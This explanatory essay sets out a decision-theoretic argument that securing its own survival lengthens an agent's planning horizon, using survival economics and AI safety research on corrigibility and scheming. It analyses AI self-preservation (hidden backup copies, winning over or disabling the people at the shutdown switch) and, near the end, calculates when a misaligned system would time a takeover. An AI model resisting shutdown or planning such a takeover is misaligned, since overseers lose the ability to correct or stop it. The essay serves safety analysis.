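# How securing its own survival can lengthen an agent's goal horizon

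## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory, an agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses actions to bring about some results rather than others. Most agents can come to an end, as when people die, rulers lose office or operators switch off machines. Such an agent has a reason to favour early results, since it may not be around for later ones. If it can make itself safer, that reason weakens and later results become worth more to it. Because it has to survive to get those results, further safety becomes worth more too. A modest gain in security could therefore start a feedback loop in which the agent plans further ahead and puts more effort into surviving.

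Economists have studied most parts of this feedback in people, in research on saving, health and life insurance. It also matters to AI safety researchers, because the ability to switch a system off is a basic protection if it misbehaves. A system that avoided shutdown once, and came to care about a more distant future as a result, would have more reason to avoid it again.

The argument has four steps.

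1. A risk of being stopped acts like a discount rate. A result ten years away is worth less to an agent that may not last ten years.
2. Self-preservation lowers that risk. An agent that guards its power supply, keeps spare copies of itself or wins over the people who could remove it is less likely to come to an end in any given year.
3. The agent therefore gives later results more weight.
4. Later results give the agent more reason to preserve itself. Staying in existence is worth whatever it makes possible, and that total has just gone up, which leads back to step 2.

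The agent need not value survival for its own sake, and its goals need not change. It only gives distant results more weight in its present choices. The steps show the direction of this change but not its size. How far an agent would go round the loop depends on how much of its impatience came from danger and on how much it must give up to become safer.

### The basic terms

The *hazard*, or hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that something destroys, shuts down or otherwise stops an agent, given that it is still running. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the standard definitions. If S(t) is the chance of lasting beyond time t, the hazard at t is the rate at which S(t) is falling, divided by S(t). A constant hazard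 h gives S(t) = exp(−ht). This is the only survival curve for which an agent's future risk doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, so an agent that has run for a century has the same chance of being stopped in the coming year as one that started yesterday.

*Pure time preference*, written ρ (rho), means valuing later results less merely because they are later, apart from any risk. Someone who would rather take a holiday this summer than next, even though they are certain to live through both, shows pure time preference. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a reward one step away. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 when it is one step away and 81 when it is two.

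Now suppose the agent survives each step with the same chance, 1 − h. A reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ, and the agent is still there to collect it with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so the expected weight is

γᵗ × (1 − h)ᵗ = [γ(1 − h)]ᵗ.

A constant chance of surviving each step multiplies the discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no risk will therefore make the same choices between rewards at different times as an agent with no time preference and a 10% chance of being stopped at each step. An observer could not tell them apart until the risk of being stopped fell, which would make only the second agent more patient.

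In continuous time the two rates add, because exp(−ρt) × exp(−ht) = exp(−(ρ + h)t). The sum ρ + h is the *effective discount rate*, the rate at which a mortal agent discounts later rewards. The agent's *horizon* is a measure of how far ahead outcomes still affect its present choices, and in the simplest model it equals 1 divided by the effective discount rate. Outcomes beyond the horizon still count, because weight declines gradually with distance and is still about 37% of its present value at the horizon.

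Step 2 of the argument requires an *endogenous hazard*, one that the agent's own actions can raise or lower. The hazard cannot fall below zero, so the effective discount rate cannot fall below ρ, the agent's rate of pure time preference. An agent with a high ρ therefore stays short-sighted however safe it becomes.

### Discounting as survival risk

Economists linked danger to impatience long before the mathematics was developed. In the 1830s the Scottish economist John Rae argued that if life lasted for ever and reason alone guided us, a pleasure fifty years off would deserve the same attention as one fifty minutes off. The American economist Irving Fisher, in *The theory of interest* (1930), called the chance of death "the most important rational factor tending to increase impatience", and added that anything that prolonged life would tend to reduce impatience. This is step 3 of the argument,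 applied to people. Fisher gave the example of a music lover choosing between a piano now and a piano next year. Either piano will outlast its owner, so having one now adds a year of playing, and that year matters more the shorter the owner's life. His classic example was sailors, especially unmarried ones, who spent lavishly under the constant risk of shipwreck, and unmarried soldiers fitted the pattern even better. Concern for one's heirs reduces impatience, because a person who cares what happens after death has less reason to hurry.

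Yaari (1965) expressed the idea as a formula in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. A consumer who does not know how long they will live weights the satisfaction from spending at each future date by both a subjective discount for delay and the probability of still being alive. Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026), in *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, point out that economists who model saving over a lifetime typically adjust discount rates for mortality in this way.

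Olivier Blanchard's *Debt, Deficits, and Finite Horizons* (1985) assumes that everyone faces the same constant chance of death at every age. The effective discount rate is then ρ + h, the rate of time preference plus the hazard of death. The assumption fits people badly, since human mortality rises steeply with age, but it suits a machine that does not wear out and that someone might switch off on any day. The model's treatment of insurance carries over less well. Blanchard's consumers can buy fair annuities, which pay survivors a premium equal to the hazard. The premium cancels the effect of mortality on how they spread their own spending over time, whereas an agent without such insurance bears the full effect.

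Hutter (2003) brought the survival reading into the theory of AI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards in an unknown environment. Such an agent needs a rule for how far ahead to count rewards. Hutter wrote that if the agent survives each cycle of action and observation with probability γ, it is appropriate to multiply rewards by γ once per cycle, which gives the agent a time scale of 1/(1 − γ) cycles. Hutter disliked the arbitrariness of that number but showed that an unlimited horizon can be worse. In his example, an agent can earn s² days of holiday by first working s days in a row, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with a known lifetime works for a while and then rests until the end, but if its lifetime is endless, another day of work would always earn it a longer holiday, so it never stops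 working and its total reward is zero.

The probability of survival is given in that passage, but in later work the agent estimates it. The probabilities that AIXI works with can add up to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and proved that its belief that it will survive increases over time. Schultheis and colleagues describe a similar but simpler case, in which an agent knows that its hazard is constant but not how high it is, so each day it survives is evidence that the hazard is low. If its initial uncertainty about the hazard is a gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀, the hazard it expects after surviving for a time t is α₀/(β₀ + t), which falls as t increases. Such agents can come to look further ahead just by surviving, without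 having done anything to protect themselves. Anyone who sees an agent's horizon grow would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the growth to the feedback.

Step 3 also depends on where the risk enters an agent's calculations. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward, the developer usually chooses the discount factor γ beforehand. If the developer chose γ to account for danger and never adjusts it, the program keeps discounting just as steeply after the danger has passed. A program responds to its own safety only if it tracks the risk separately, as something that can end its stream of rewards. *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) outlines research toward agents that could do something close to this by estimating the hazard of their environment and picking a discount factor to match.

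### Instrumental convergence and corrigibility

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, including survival. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), listing self-preservation alongside means such as acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. He argued that when an agent's goal reaches some way into the future, the agent can often further it by still being around later, and so has a reason to survive. The thesis takes the agent's goal horizon as given and derives a motive to survive. The feedback argument adds that better chances of survival can lengthen the horizon. Current systems show some sign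 of the motive that Omohundro and Bostrom described, mixed with others. In *SurvAIval* (2026), a set of tests of AI agents that use software tools, the agents cited their task in 30% of the episodes in which they showed self-preservation, and their own fate in 37%.

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and shutdown by those responsible for it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the term to the research literature in *Corrigibility* (2015). They argued that an agent that maximises some measure of success will by default resist both shutdown and changes to its goals, since either would usually leave it with less of what it now aims at. They asked whether a designer could give an agent goals that would make it stop when someone pressed a shutdown button, without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the press.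 None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. Later theorems show that a more patient agent, meaning one that gives more weight to the future, will give up more now to control what happens to the button. If an agent becomes more patient as its survival becomes more secure, then one that has already escaped some of its controls should be harder to correct than it was at the start.

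### Partial versions of the loop

No single work appears to state the whole loop for an agent that faces shutdown. The argument combines ideas from the economics of survival and the theory of shutdown, and several writers have come close to it by starting from one or the other.

The economists Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, modelled consumers who work to reduce their own discounting of the future. Mortality is one factor in how patient these consumers become, so in this account danger can alter time preference itself as well as adding a separate risk. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, worked on something like step 4. A person can die only once, so protection against one disease is worth little to someone about to die of another. Removing one danger therefore makes guarding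 against the other more worthwhile. In data from the United Nations' immunisation programme, Dow and colleagues found evidence of such spillovers between causes of death that are linked by behaviour but not medically.

*Human Capital Formation* (Galama and van Kippersluis, 2022), a theory of how people invest in their health and skills, comes closest to describing the full circle. Spending on health makes a longer life possible, a longer life makes skills more worth acquiring, and health and skills together raise income, which pays for more of both. Galama and van Kippersluis call this a virtuous cycle. They split the effect of better health on later skills into the part that would occur even if lifespan were fixed and the part that works through a longer life. The first part is small and fades out, so a lasting effect depends on people being able to extend their own lives. In their theory,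 that ability is necessary but not sufficient, because schools, medicine and the labour market also have to make the investment worthwhile. Unlike the four steps, their cycle runs partly through income, and an AI system with no earnings of its own would need some other resource in that place.

Falk, Hermle and Sunde (2019), in *Longevity and Patience*, described a vicious version of the same circle, in which high mortality goes with low patience, and low patience with little investment in education and skills, resulting in a poverty trap. They treated longer life as a cause of patience. The 2026 version by Sunde and colleagues keeps the association but withdraws the causal claim, so step 3 is less firmly supported in people than the 2019 wording implied.

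*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that humans shut down with probability p at each step unless it accepts a one-time penalty to seize control. Its effective discount factor is γ(1 − p) before the takeover and γ afterwards, so its horizon lengthens. The model doesn't produce a feedback loop, because the takeover always succeeds and removes all the shutdown risk at once, leaving the agent no danger to reduce in a second round. The loop requires safety to come in stages, with each stage changing the value of the next.

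## How much further ahead a safer agent should plan

To see what each stage of added safety is worth, take an agent that earns a steady reward of u per year while it runs and nothing once it stops. With pure time preference ρ and a constant hazard h, it discounts later rewards at the rate ρ + h. Adding up the discounted rewards over all future years gives the value to the agent of staying in existence:

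V = u/(ρ + h).

An agent's horizon is T = 1/(ρ + h), where ρ is its time preference and h is its hazard rate. If it earns a reward of u per year, the value of carrying on is V = uT. With a time preference of 1% a year and a hazard rate of 10% a year, the horizon is 9.1 years. Such an agent would value carrying on as much as receiving 9.1 years' reward today and then stopping.

Economists value human lives in much the same way. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, added up the money value of each future year of an American's life, discounting each year for interest and for the chance of dying before it. In their model, the value of remaining life behaves like the price of an asset, growing at the interest rate plus the hazard and shrinking by the worth of the year just past. If the hazard and the worth of a year never changed, the value would stay constant at u/(r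 + h), with the interest rate r in place of ρ. Real mortality rises with age, so remaining life starts to lose value well before the individual years do. Murphy and Topel estimated that a single year is worth most at around age 50, when it exceeds $350,000. Remaining life is worth most at around 30, when it reaches $7 million, and falls to $2 million by 70.

### What each cut in the hazard adds

The table starts with a hazard of 10% a year and halves it five times.

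| Hazard per year | Horizon if ρ = 1% (years) | Years added by the last halving | Horizon if ρ = 0 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 | – | 10 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 7.6 | 20 |
| 2.5% | 28.6 | 11.9 | 40 |
| 1.25% | 44.4 | 15.9 | 80 |
| 0.625% | 61.5 | 17.1 | 160 |
| 0.3125% | 76.2 | 14.7 | 320 |

With ρ at 1%, the agent ends up 32 times safer and looks about eight times as far ahead.

Each further percentage point cut from the hazard adds more to the horizon than the one before. Lowering the hazard from 10% to 9% adds 0.9 years, from 5% to 4% adds 3.3, from 2% to 1% adds 16.7, and from 1% to zero adds 50. A small permanent cut of size d is worth about d × uT², because it protects a future worth uT and keeps protecting it for as long as the agent looks ahead, which brings in the second factor of T. This expression combines steps 3 and 4 of the argument. If the horizon doubles, the next small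 permanent cut becomes four times as valuable, while the value of a cut that lasts only a year, about d × uT, doubles. A lasting safeguard, such as a hidden spare copy, therefore strengthens the loop more than one that the agent must renew every year.

Halvings follow a different pattern, because each one removes fewer percentage points than the last. A halving lengthens the horizon most when the hazard is close to ρ. At ρ = 1%, the most valuable halving runs from 1.41% to 0.71% and adds 17.2 years. Below that, most of the agent's discounting comes from time preference, which safety doesn't affect, and the gains shrink. The horizon can approach 1/ρ, here 100 years, but never pass it. An agent with a time preference of 5% has a ceiling of 20 years, so even perfect safety could only triple the horizon it has at a hazard of 10%. Dangers that the agent can't influence also lower the ceiling.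 If 2 percentage points of the hazard are beyond its control and ρ is 1%, the ceiling is 33 years.

If an agent has no time preference, its horizon is 1/h, where h is the hazard rate, so each halving of the hazard doubles the horizon, without limit. *Optimal Lifetime Utility When Time Preference Depends on Survival Probabilities* (Acharya and Balvers, 2001) models people of this kind, who act to maximize their life expectancy. This aim could come from natural selection or from children copying people who live long. Any impatience these people show comes from their circumstances. If their consumption is constant and age doesn't affect their health, they discount the future at the hazard rate. If the hazard varies but consumption protects health equally well at every age, their discount rate is 1 divided by their expected remaining years of life. Acharya and Balvers supposed that hunter-gatherers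 who had survived early childhood could expect to live another 30 to 35 years, which gives a discount rate of about 3% a year. They thought this was in the right range for people today, but warned against taking the figure too seriously.

Their model also contains a version of step 4. Consumption keeps people alive, and the benefit of consuming more at some date is the resulting fall in the hazard, multiplied by the chance of reaching that date and by the years of life the person could then expect, which a sudden death would take away. The published version, *Time Preference and Life Cycle Consumption with Endogenous Survival* (2004), also links discounting to expected remaining life.

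An agent could also raise the ceiling on its horizon by lowering ρ. Consumers in Becker and Mulligan's model put effort into reducing their own discount on the future, and by the formula above, this effort lengthens the horizon far more for those who are already safe. Cutting ρ from 1% to 0.5% adds 0.4 years at a hazard of 10%, and 47 years at a hazard of 0.3125%. Safety and patience would therefore each increase the value of gaining more of the other. However, an artificial agent might not want to change its ρ, because a more patient version of itself would make choices that are wrong by its present preferences.

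### What stops the loop

How far an agent reduces its hazard depends on how much reward it must give up to do so, and on whether it gives that up all at once or over time. Suppose that each halving of the hazard requires giving up one year's reward, once, and takes effect immediately. An agent with ρ = 1% and a hazard of 10% would make nine halvings, which would lower the hazard to about 0.02% and lengthen the horizon to 98 years. It would stop there because a tenth would add slightly less than a year. An agent with no time preference would keep going on those terms, because each halving adds twice as many years as the one before. It would stop only if the reward it had to give up more than doubled from one halving to the next. That could happen, since an agent will probably deal first with the dangers that take the least reward to reduce.

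The result changes if safety needs upkeep, as guards, backups and political alliances do. To halve its hazard h, an agent would permanently give up at most a share (h/2)/(ρ + h) of its yearly reward. With ρ at 1%, this is 45% at a hazard of 10%, 28% at 1.25% and 12% at 0.3125%. The safer the agent is, the less it will give up for another halving, because a longer life also means more years of giving up reward. Its horizon still lengthens, but its effort per halving doesn't grow. Effort would grow if the agent could keep cutting its hazard by a fixed number of percentage points for a fixed yearly sacrifice. It would give up as much as 9% of its reward to go from 10% to 9%, and as much as 33% to go from 2% to 1%.

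The agent may also do better to spend its resources on improving each year than on extending its life, an option the formula leaves out by holding the yearly reward at u. Galama and van Kippersluis studied this choice by comparing people who can lengthen their lives with people whose lifespan is fixed. If lifespan is fixed, people put all their extra wealth into consumption and leisure rather than health or skills. Those who start out healthier spend less on their health, since they will die at the same age regardless. If people can extend their lives, they invest some of their extra wealth in both health and skills, and they live longer.

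The difference comes from diminishing returns. One more pleasure adds little to a year that is already pleasant, but an extra year adds a whole year's worth of pleasures. The same reasoning suggests that the loop will be stronger in agents that can use only so much at a time, and weaker in agents for which doubling this year's resources doubles this year's reward. Galama and van Kippersluis first derived their results under restrictive assumptions about how people produce health and skills, then found the same pattern in a more general model fitted to data. In their theory, people die when their health falls to a minimum level, and their rate of time preference never changes, so a longer horizon just means a later death. The case for investing more in a longer future therefore doesn't depend on treating risk as a discount rate.

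### The short-horizon trap

Protection often takes time to arrive. Suppose that an agent has to pay one year's reward now for a measure that will halve its hazard five years from now. The measure is worthless if the agent doesn't last that long, so its value in years of reward is

exp(−5(ρ + h)) × [1/(ρ + h/2) − 1/(ρ + h)].

The second factor is the gain from a halving, as in the first table, and the first factor discounts that gain for the wait. With ρ at 1%, the results are as follows.

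| Hazard per year | Chance of lasting five years | Value if the measure works at once (years of reward) | Value if it works after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 29% | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 8% | 1.9 | 0.15 |

At a hazard of 10%, the agent gets back more than four times what it pays for a safety measure. At 50%, it gets back less than a sixth, so it doesn't buy the measure and stays in danger. The agent breaks even at a hazard of about 25%. This threshold is low mostly because the measure takes time to work; one that worked at once would be worth buying at any hazard up to about 97%. An agent in great danger may therefore never start the loop, even though it has the most danger to remove.

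This calculation assumes that only one halving is available. A planner that understood the loop would also count the later halvings that the first one makes worthwhile. If each of them also requires giving up a year's reward and takes five years, the first is worth 28 years of reward at a hazard of 10%, instead of 4.4. At 50% it is worth about 0.6, still less than the year of reward given up for it. Foresight raises the break-even hazard to about 45% but doesn't remove the trap. A far-sighted agent can also see most of the benefit of safety before going round the loop, so it may accept a first halving that doesn't look worthwhile by itself.

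Research on how much people will pay for safety gives some support to the idea of the trap. In *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) found that, under assumptions they considered reasonable, a person who faces other mortal dangers would pay less to reduce a particular one. The effect can be substantial when the other dangers are large, but it is negligible when they are small. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner describe a similar effect for humanity as a whole, which they call the paradox of doom.

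There is also an opposite effect. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, describe the standard model of a person who may die in the current period and can pay to reduce that risk. In this model, the person will pay more when the danger is greater, because money matters less to someone who will probably not live to spend it. Economists call this the "dead-anyway" effect. If a person doesn't care what happens to their money after death and has a 50% chance of dying, they would pay twice as much for the same small reduction in risk as an equally rich person in almost no danger.

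Whether an endangered agent falls into the trap therefore depends on what it has to give up. In the five-year example, it gives up reward that it would certainly have enjoyed today. If it gave up the reward only when the protection started, it would do so only if it was still running, so the wait would reduce the expected loss and the expected benefit by the same factor. At a hazard of 50%, the agent would then accept, because it would be giving up one year's reward for a gain of 1.9. Credit, or a protector willing to wait for what it is owed, could get an agent out of the trap.

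Luck could do the same. If an outside event reduced the hazard from 50% to 20%, the agent would start to invest in protection and continue without further help. Two agents that differ only in their initial danger can therefore end up in very different positions. Falk and colleagues built a model with the same kind of threshold to explain why some countries stay poor. People in the model live for up to two periods. In the first, they choose whether to give up some working time for an education that benefits them in the second, and they weight the second period by their patience multiplied by their chance of surviving to see it. The more educated one generation is, the better the next generation's chance of survival.

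Falk and colleagues began with a case in which patience is fixed and education is expensive. Whatever its initial chance of survival, this society ends up with no education and short lives. They then let patience rise with the chance of survival. If this effect is strong enough, a second stable outcome appears, with some education and longer lives, and a society moves towards it if its initial chance of survival is above a tipping point. If the effect is stronger still, only the better outcome remains, and every society moves towards it. The model is a limited guide to a single agent because the benefits pass from one generation to the next, so nobody in it lengthens their own life. It also assumes that longer lives make people more patient, a causal claim that Sunde and colleagues no longer make.

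In Acharya and Balvers's model, people can fall into danger as well as stay in it. Someone who becomes poorer can afford less of the consumption that protects their health, so they expect a shorter life and discount the future more steeply. They then consume relatively more now and save less, which makes them poorer still. Acharya and Balvers called this a cycle of poverty and pointed out that each step is rational.

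### Several dangers at once

Most agents face more than one danger, and the hazards add up. Removing one hazard lengthens an agent's horizon more when the others are smaller. Suppose an agent with ρ = 1% can remove a hazard of 5% a year. If another danger contributes a further 10%, removing the first adds 2.8 years to the agent's horizon. If the other danger contributes only 1%, removing the first adds 35.7 years.

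This is the same effect that Dow and colleagues described for diseases. Murphy and Topel derived it for any two causes of death and called it a form of increasing returns. It also extends to quality of life, since a treatment for Alzheimer's disease makes old age better and so more worth reaching. They estimated that the fall in American mortality since 1970 had raised the value of further progress in health by about 18%. In the constant-hazard model, an 18% rise in the value of a small cut in the hazard would correspond to a horizon only about 9% longer, which is a modest effect and far from a runaway process.

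Facing several dangers also affects the order in which an agent protects itself. Dow and colleagues argued that people will spend on the most pressing danger until it is no worse than the next, rather than waste resources on more distant threats. Likewise, an agent that had dealt with an unrelated danger, such as hardware failure, would have more reason to guard against someone switching it off.

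### Hazards that depend on the agent's actions

So far the agent has bought safety as a separate good. In general, the hazard depends on the situation the agent is in, its state s, and on the action a that it takes there. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to write such problems. If r(s, a) is the immediate reward and h(s, a) the chance that the agent stops before the next step, the value of being in state s is

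V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − h(s, a)) × E V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. The agent's choice of action now helps to set its effective discount factor, γ(1 − h(s, a)). An action that lowers the hazard by some amount is worth a sacrifice of immediate reward up to γ × (the reduction in hazard) × E V(s′), if it leads to the same next states. The better the agent's prospects, the more reward it should give up now to protect them.

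Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues built learning programs for this kind of problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022). In their setting, an observer watches the program and can end the run. Each action may add to a running total of annoyance, and the chance of termination rises with the total along an S-shaped curve. The program has to learn what annoys the observer from when its runs end. It then uses its estimated chance of survival as a changing discount factor, giving later rewards less weight when the total is high.

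They tested the method in a driving game called Backseat Driver, in which a program earns reward for overtaking other cars and a passenger can end the ride. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road. A standard program that ignored termination scored 5.3 on average, one that received a fixed penalty whenever the ride ended scored 5.9, and the new method scored 8.7, which fell to 6.9 without the changing discount factor. For another version, five people marked the points at which they would have stopped the car, and the researchers trained a model on 512 of these decisions to play the passenger. The standard program scored 4.9, the one with the penalty scored 7.4, and the new method scored 8.3, which fell to 5.9 without the changing discount factor. These results show that a program can do better at its task when it tracks its own chance of being stopped.

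Tennenholtz and colleagues remarked that avoiding termination and collecting reward are aligned goals, though they may seem to conflict, because a program that survives longer can collect more. This is harmless in their game, since the only way to survive is to drive as the passenger likes. But the equation doesn't distinguish between ways of lowering the hazard h(s, a), so the agent values pleasing the person at the switch and disabling the switch equally if both lower the hazard by the same amount and sacrifice the same reward.

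The S-shaped curve produces another version of the trap. Near the top, termination is almost certain, so one more offence hardly changes its probability. Tennenholtz and colleagues discussed this flat stretch because it makes the observer's dislikes harder to learn. It also gives an agent that expects to be stopped anyway less reason to behave well.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used an artificial hazard as a training tool. Their programs control simulated bodies that should stay within limits on speed, force and muscle use. Each violation lowers a "continuation probability", which reduces both the immediate reward and the weight of all later rewards. In one version the simulation carries on as before, so a violation shortens the program's horizon without ending its run. With this method, a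 simulated human body with 90 muscles reached its most lifelike walk after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for an established method.

Milosevic and colleagues also show how easily a designer can create a motive to survive by accident. In an ordinary problem that never ends and has a fixed discount factor, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. It does once actions affect survival, because only a program that is still running collects the constant. They proved that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to adding a survival bonus proportional to that constant. Their walking programs received a reward of 1 minus the effort they used, and the 1 acted as a reward for staying in operation. The same reasoning applies to u in the value formula, which measures how much better a year of running is than having stopped. If u were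 negative, a longer life would add to the agent's losses, and the agent would have reason to raise its hazard.

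## Which agents and which dangers the argument covers

Becoming safer lengthens an agent's horizon only by lowering its risk of dying. The loop therefore has less effect on an agent that is short-sighted for some other reason, or one that would still get most of what it wants if it died.

### Longer plans and longer goals

An agent's plans can reach further into the future without any change in its final goal. For example, a program might aim to maximise a company's total profit and have to manage each project itself until the project pays. If it expects its operators to switch it off within a year, it will choose projects that pay quickly. Once it expects to keep running, it will choose slower projects with larger returns.

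A program that aims to maximise this year's profit has a short outlook because the deadline is part of its goal, and safety gives it no reason to change that goal. Nor does safety give an agent a reason to change a built-in discount rate. An agent that discounts unevenly, so that a day's delay matters more tomorrow than next year, does have a motive to rewrite its preferences, because it can foresee abandoning its own plans. But it would rewrite them to keep its present plans in force, which need not make it more patient.

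Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later, and considers how far ahead the goals of AI systems might reach. In one example, a system cares about getting gold coins over the next six months but could not escape its developers' control for at least a year. It has no incentive to scheme to escape, however likely it is to survive the year.

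An agent with a deadline also has little to gain from safety. If the hazard is 10% a year, an agent that counts only the next six months can expect 0.488 years of reward. Removing the hazard would raise this to 0.5, a gain of four and a half days. For an agent that has an open-ended goal and discounts future reward by 1% a year, the same change would raise the expected value of continuing from 9.1 years of reward to 100.

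Carlsmith observes that discussions of scheming sometimes assume that an AI system's goals will be "temporally impartial", giving a result the same weight whenever it happens. He finds the arguments for expecting this fairly weak. Developers have reasons to train systems that plan over long periods, but such a system can still have a deadline, for example if its goal is to maximise profit over a year. He adds that a goal with a short time horizon may be enough to motivate scheming, because if AI progress is fast, an opportunity to escape could arrive within months.

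The size of a later reward matters as well as its distance. At an effective discount rate of 11% a year, a reward fifty years away has about 1/245 of its full weight, so an agent would still prefer it to an immediate reward if the later one were 250 times larger. Carlsmith imagines a system that could make a dozen paperclips during training, or 10⁷⁰ if it escaped and took part in a takeover. If every paperclip counts equally, even a tiny chance of the second outcome outweighs the first. Such a system would plan far beyond its horizon even while in great danger, and extra safety would change its choices very little. A system that wanted only to make at least one paperclip would have little reason to wait.

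### Goals that outlast the agent

The risk of death is a reason to discount only those results that death would prevent. Someone who plants oaks for the next generation doesn't need to live to see them grow. The relevant risk for such an agent is the hazard to its goal, the chance per year that work towards the goal ends. This is lower than the hazard to the agent if copies or successors would carry on. *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, another part of Carlsmith's report, describes AI systems of this kind, which have reason to want agents with their goal to survive and gain power. The hazard to the goal can also be higher than the hazard to the agent, because retraining might leave a system running with a different goal, which would serve the old goal no better than shutdown.

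Growiec and Prettner (2025) worked out the difference for people in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their model, everyone faces the same chance m of dying each year, humanity faces a chance M of extinction, and people have no other reason to discount. A selfish person discounts at about m + M, since either event would end their life. Someone who values the welfare of their whole dynasty discounts at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. This rate is about M if births exactly replace deaths.

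Growiec and Prettner also considered the standpoint of a gene. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births make up for only part of what deaths remove, and part of m stays in the discount rate. If m is 2% and M is 0.1%, the horizon is about 48 years for a selfish person and 1,000 years for a stable dynasty. It is about 90 years when births make up for half of the loss.

An AI system's successors may also inherit its goal imperfectly. Suppose that whenever a system stops, an equally capable successor with the same goal takes over with probability q. The hazard to the goal is then h(1 − q). If h is 10%, q is 90% and ρ is 1%, the hazard to the goal is 1% and the horizon is 50 years, compared with 9.1 years for a system whose goal would end with it. The system with likely successors plans far ahead without having done anything to protect itself, even though it expects to last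 only ten years.

Having successors also gives the system less reason to resist its own shutdown and a strong reason to influence what replaces it. Halving only its own hazard is worth 4.2 years of reward, compared with 7.6 years for the system without successors. Halving the hazard for the whole line is worth 16.7 years, and so is raising q from 90% to 95%.

An AI system that is going to be replaced might not have much influence over its successors. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, that is too weak to take control and should expect more capable systems to replace it. Its successors might happen to share its goals, but developers could make that less likely by changing the training data. A successor might reward it for its help, but the two could not agree on terms beforehand.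 To shape its successor's training, it would have to work in secret and succeed at a task similar to one its own developers had already failed at. If it cared about its own welfare, even a successor with similar preferences would not help it, because that successor would care about the successor's own welfare instead.

Redwood Research suggests that developers offer such a system a deal. If the system revealed its misalignment and helped make later systems safe, the developers would donate to a foundation that serves its interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal. For a system whose goal can outlast it, the risk of shutdown would not reduce the value of this payment, but the risk of people breaking their promise would.

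Growiec and Prettner's paradox of doom concerns extinction, which leaves no survivors and which births cannot offset. People who come to believe that M is higher therefore raise their discount rate by the full increase in M, however much they care about their descendants. They then have less reason to invest in distant benefits, including the prevention of extinction. But if they believe a preventive measure will work, they would expect the danger to fall, which would make them more patient again. Growiec and Prettner inferred the paradox from the discount rate and did not model how much people would spend on prevention. Like the short-horizon trap, the paradox should apply mainly to measures that take years to work.

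A known end date does not make an agent discount the future the way a hazard does. In Growiec and Prettner's model, if people know when humanity will end, M drops out of the discount rate and only m remains. Likewise, an AI system that knew its developers would retire it on a fixed date, and that faced no other danger, would have no reason to hurry before then. If it also had no time preference, postponing retirement by a year would add exactly one year of reward, however many years it had already gained. Because the gain from each postponement would not grow, the feedback would not arise.

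### Dangers the agent cannot remove

An AI system could escape shutdown and still lose its goal to retraining, or lose its position to a newer model. If ρ is 1%, the risk of shutdown is 10% a year, and the risk of retraining or replacement is 20% a year, the horizon is 3.2 years. Removing only the risk of shutdown lengthens it to 4.8 years, removing only the risk of retraining or replacement lengthens it to 9.1, and removing both lengthens it to 100. A system that learned to avoid shutdown would therefore look only slightly further ahead if its developers often retrained and replaced their systems.

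*Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from these other risks that a misaligned AI system might try to seize power early, while it was still weak enough for people to defeat. A common assumption is instead that such a system would hide its aims until it was strong enough to be sure of winning. If the system waited, though, training might change its goal, or its developers might abandon the model for a better one. It would have to weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances of success improved. The author guesses that the risk of abandonment is smaller than the risk from training, but harder for the system to do anything about.

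*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that the same rule governs decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning. An agent should wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates are equal. Suppose a system's chance of a successful takeover starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year. After t years, that chance is growing at a proportional rate of 1/t per year, so the system should act when t equals its horizon, which is 1 divided by its effective discount rate.

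With the risks above, the system would act after 3.2 years, with a 16% chance of success. If it had removed the risk of shutdown, it would wait 4.8 years and have a 24% chance. If it had removed every danger, it would wait the full 20 years, until success was certain. The calculation leaves out what the system could achieve under human control and what a failed attempt would cost it, which are both further reasons to wait. It also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the advantage and AI anticipates that they may shut it down. Each side might have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

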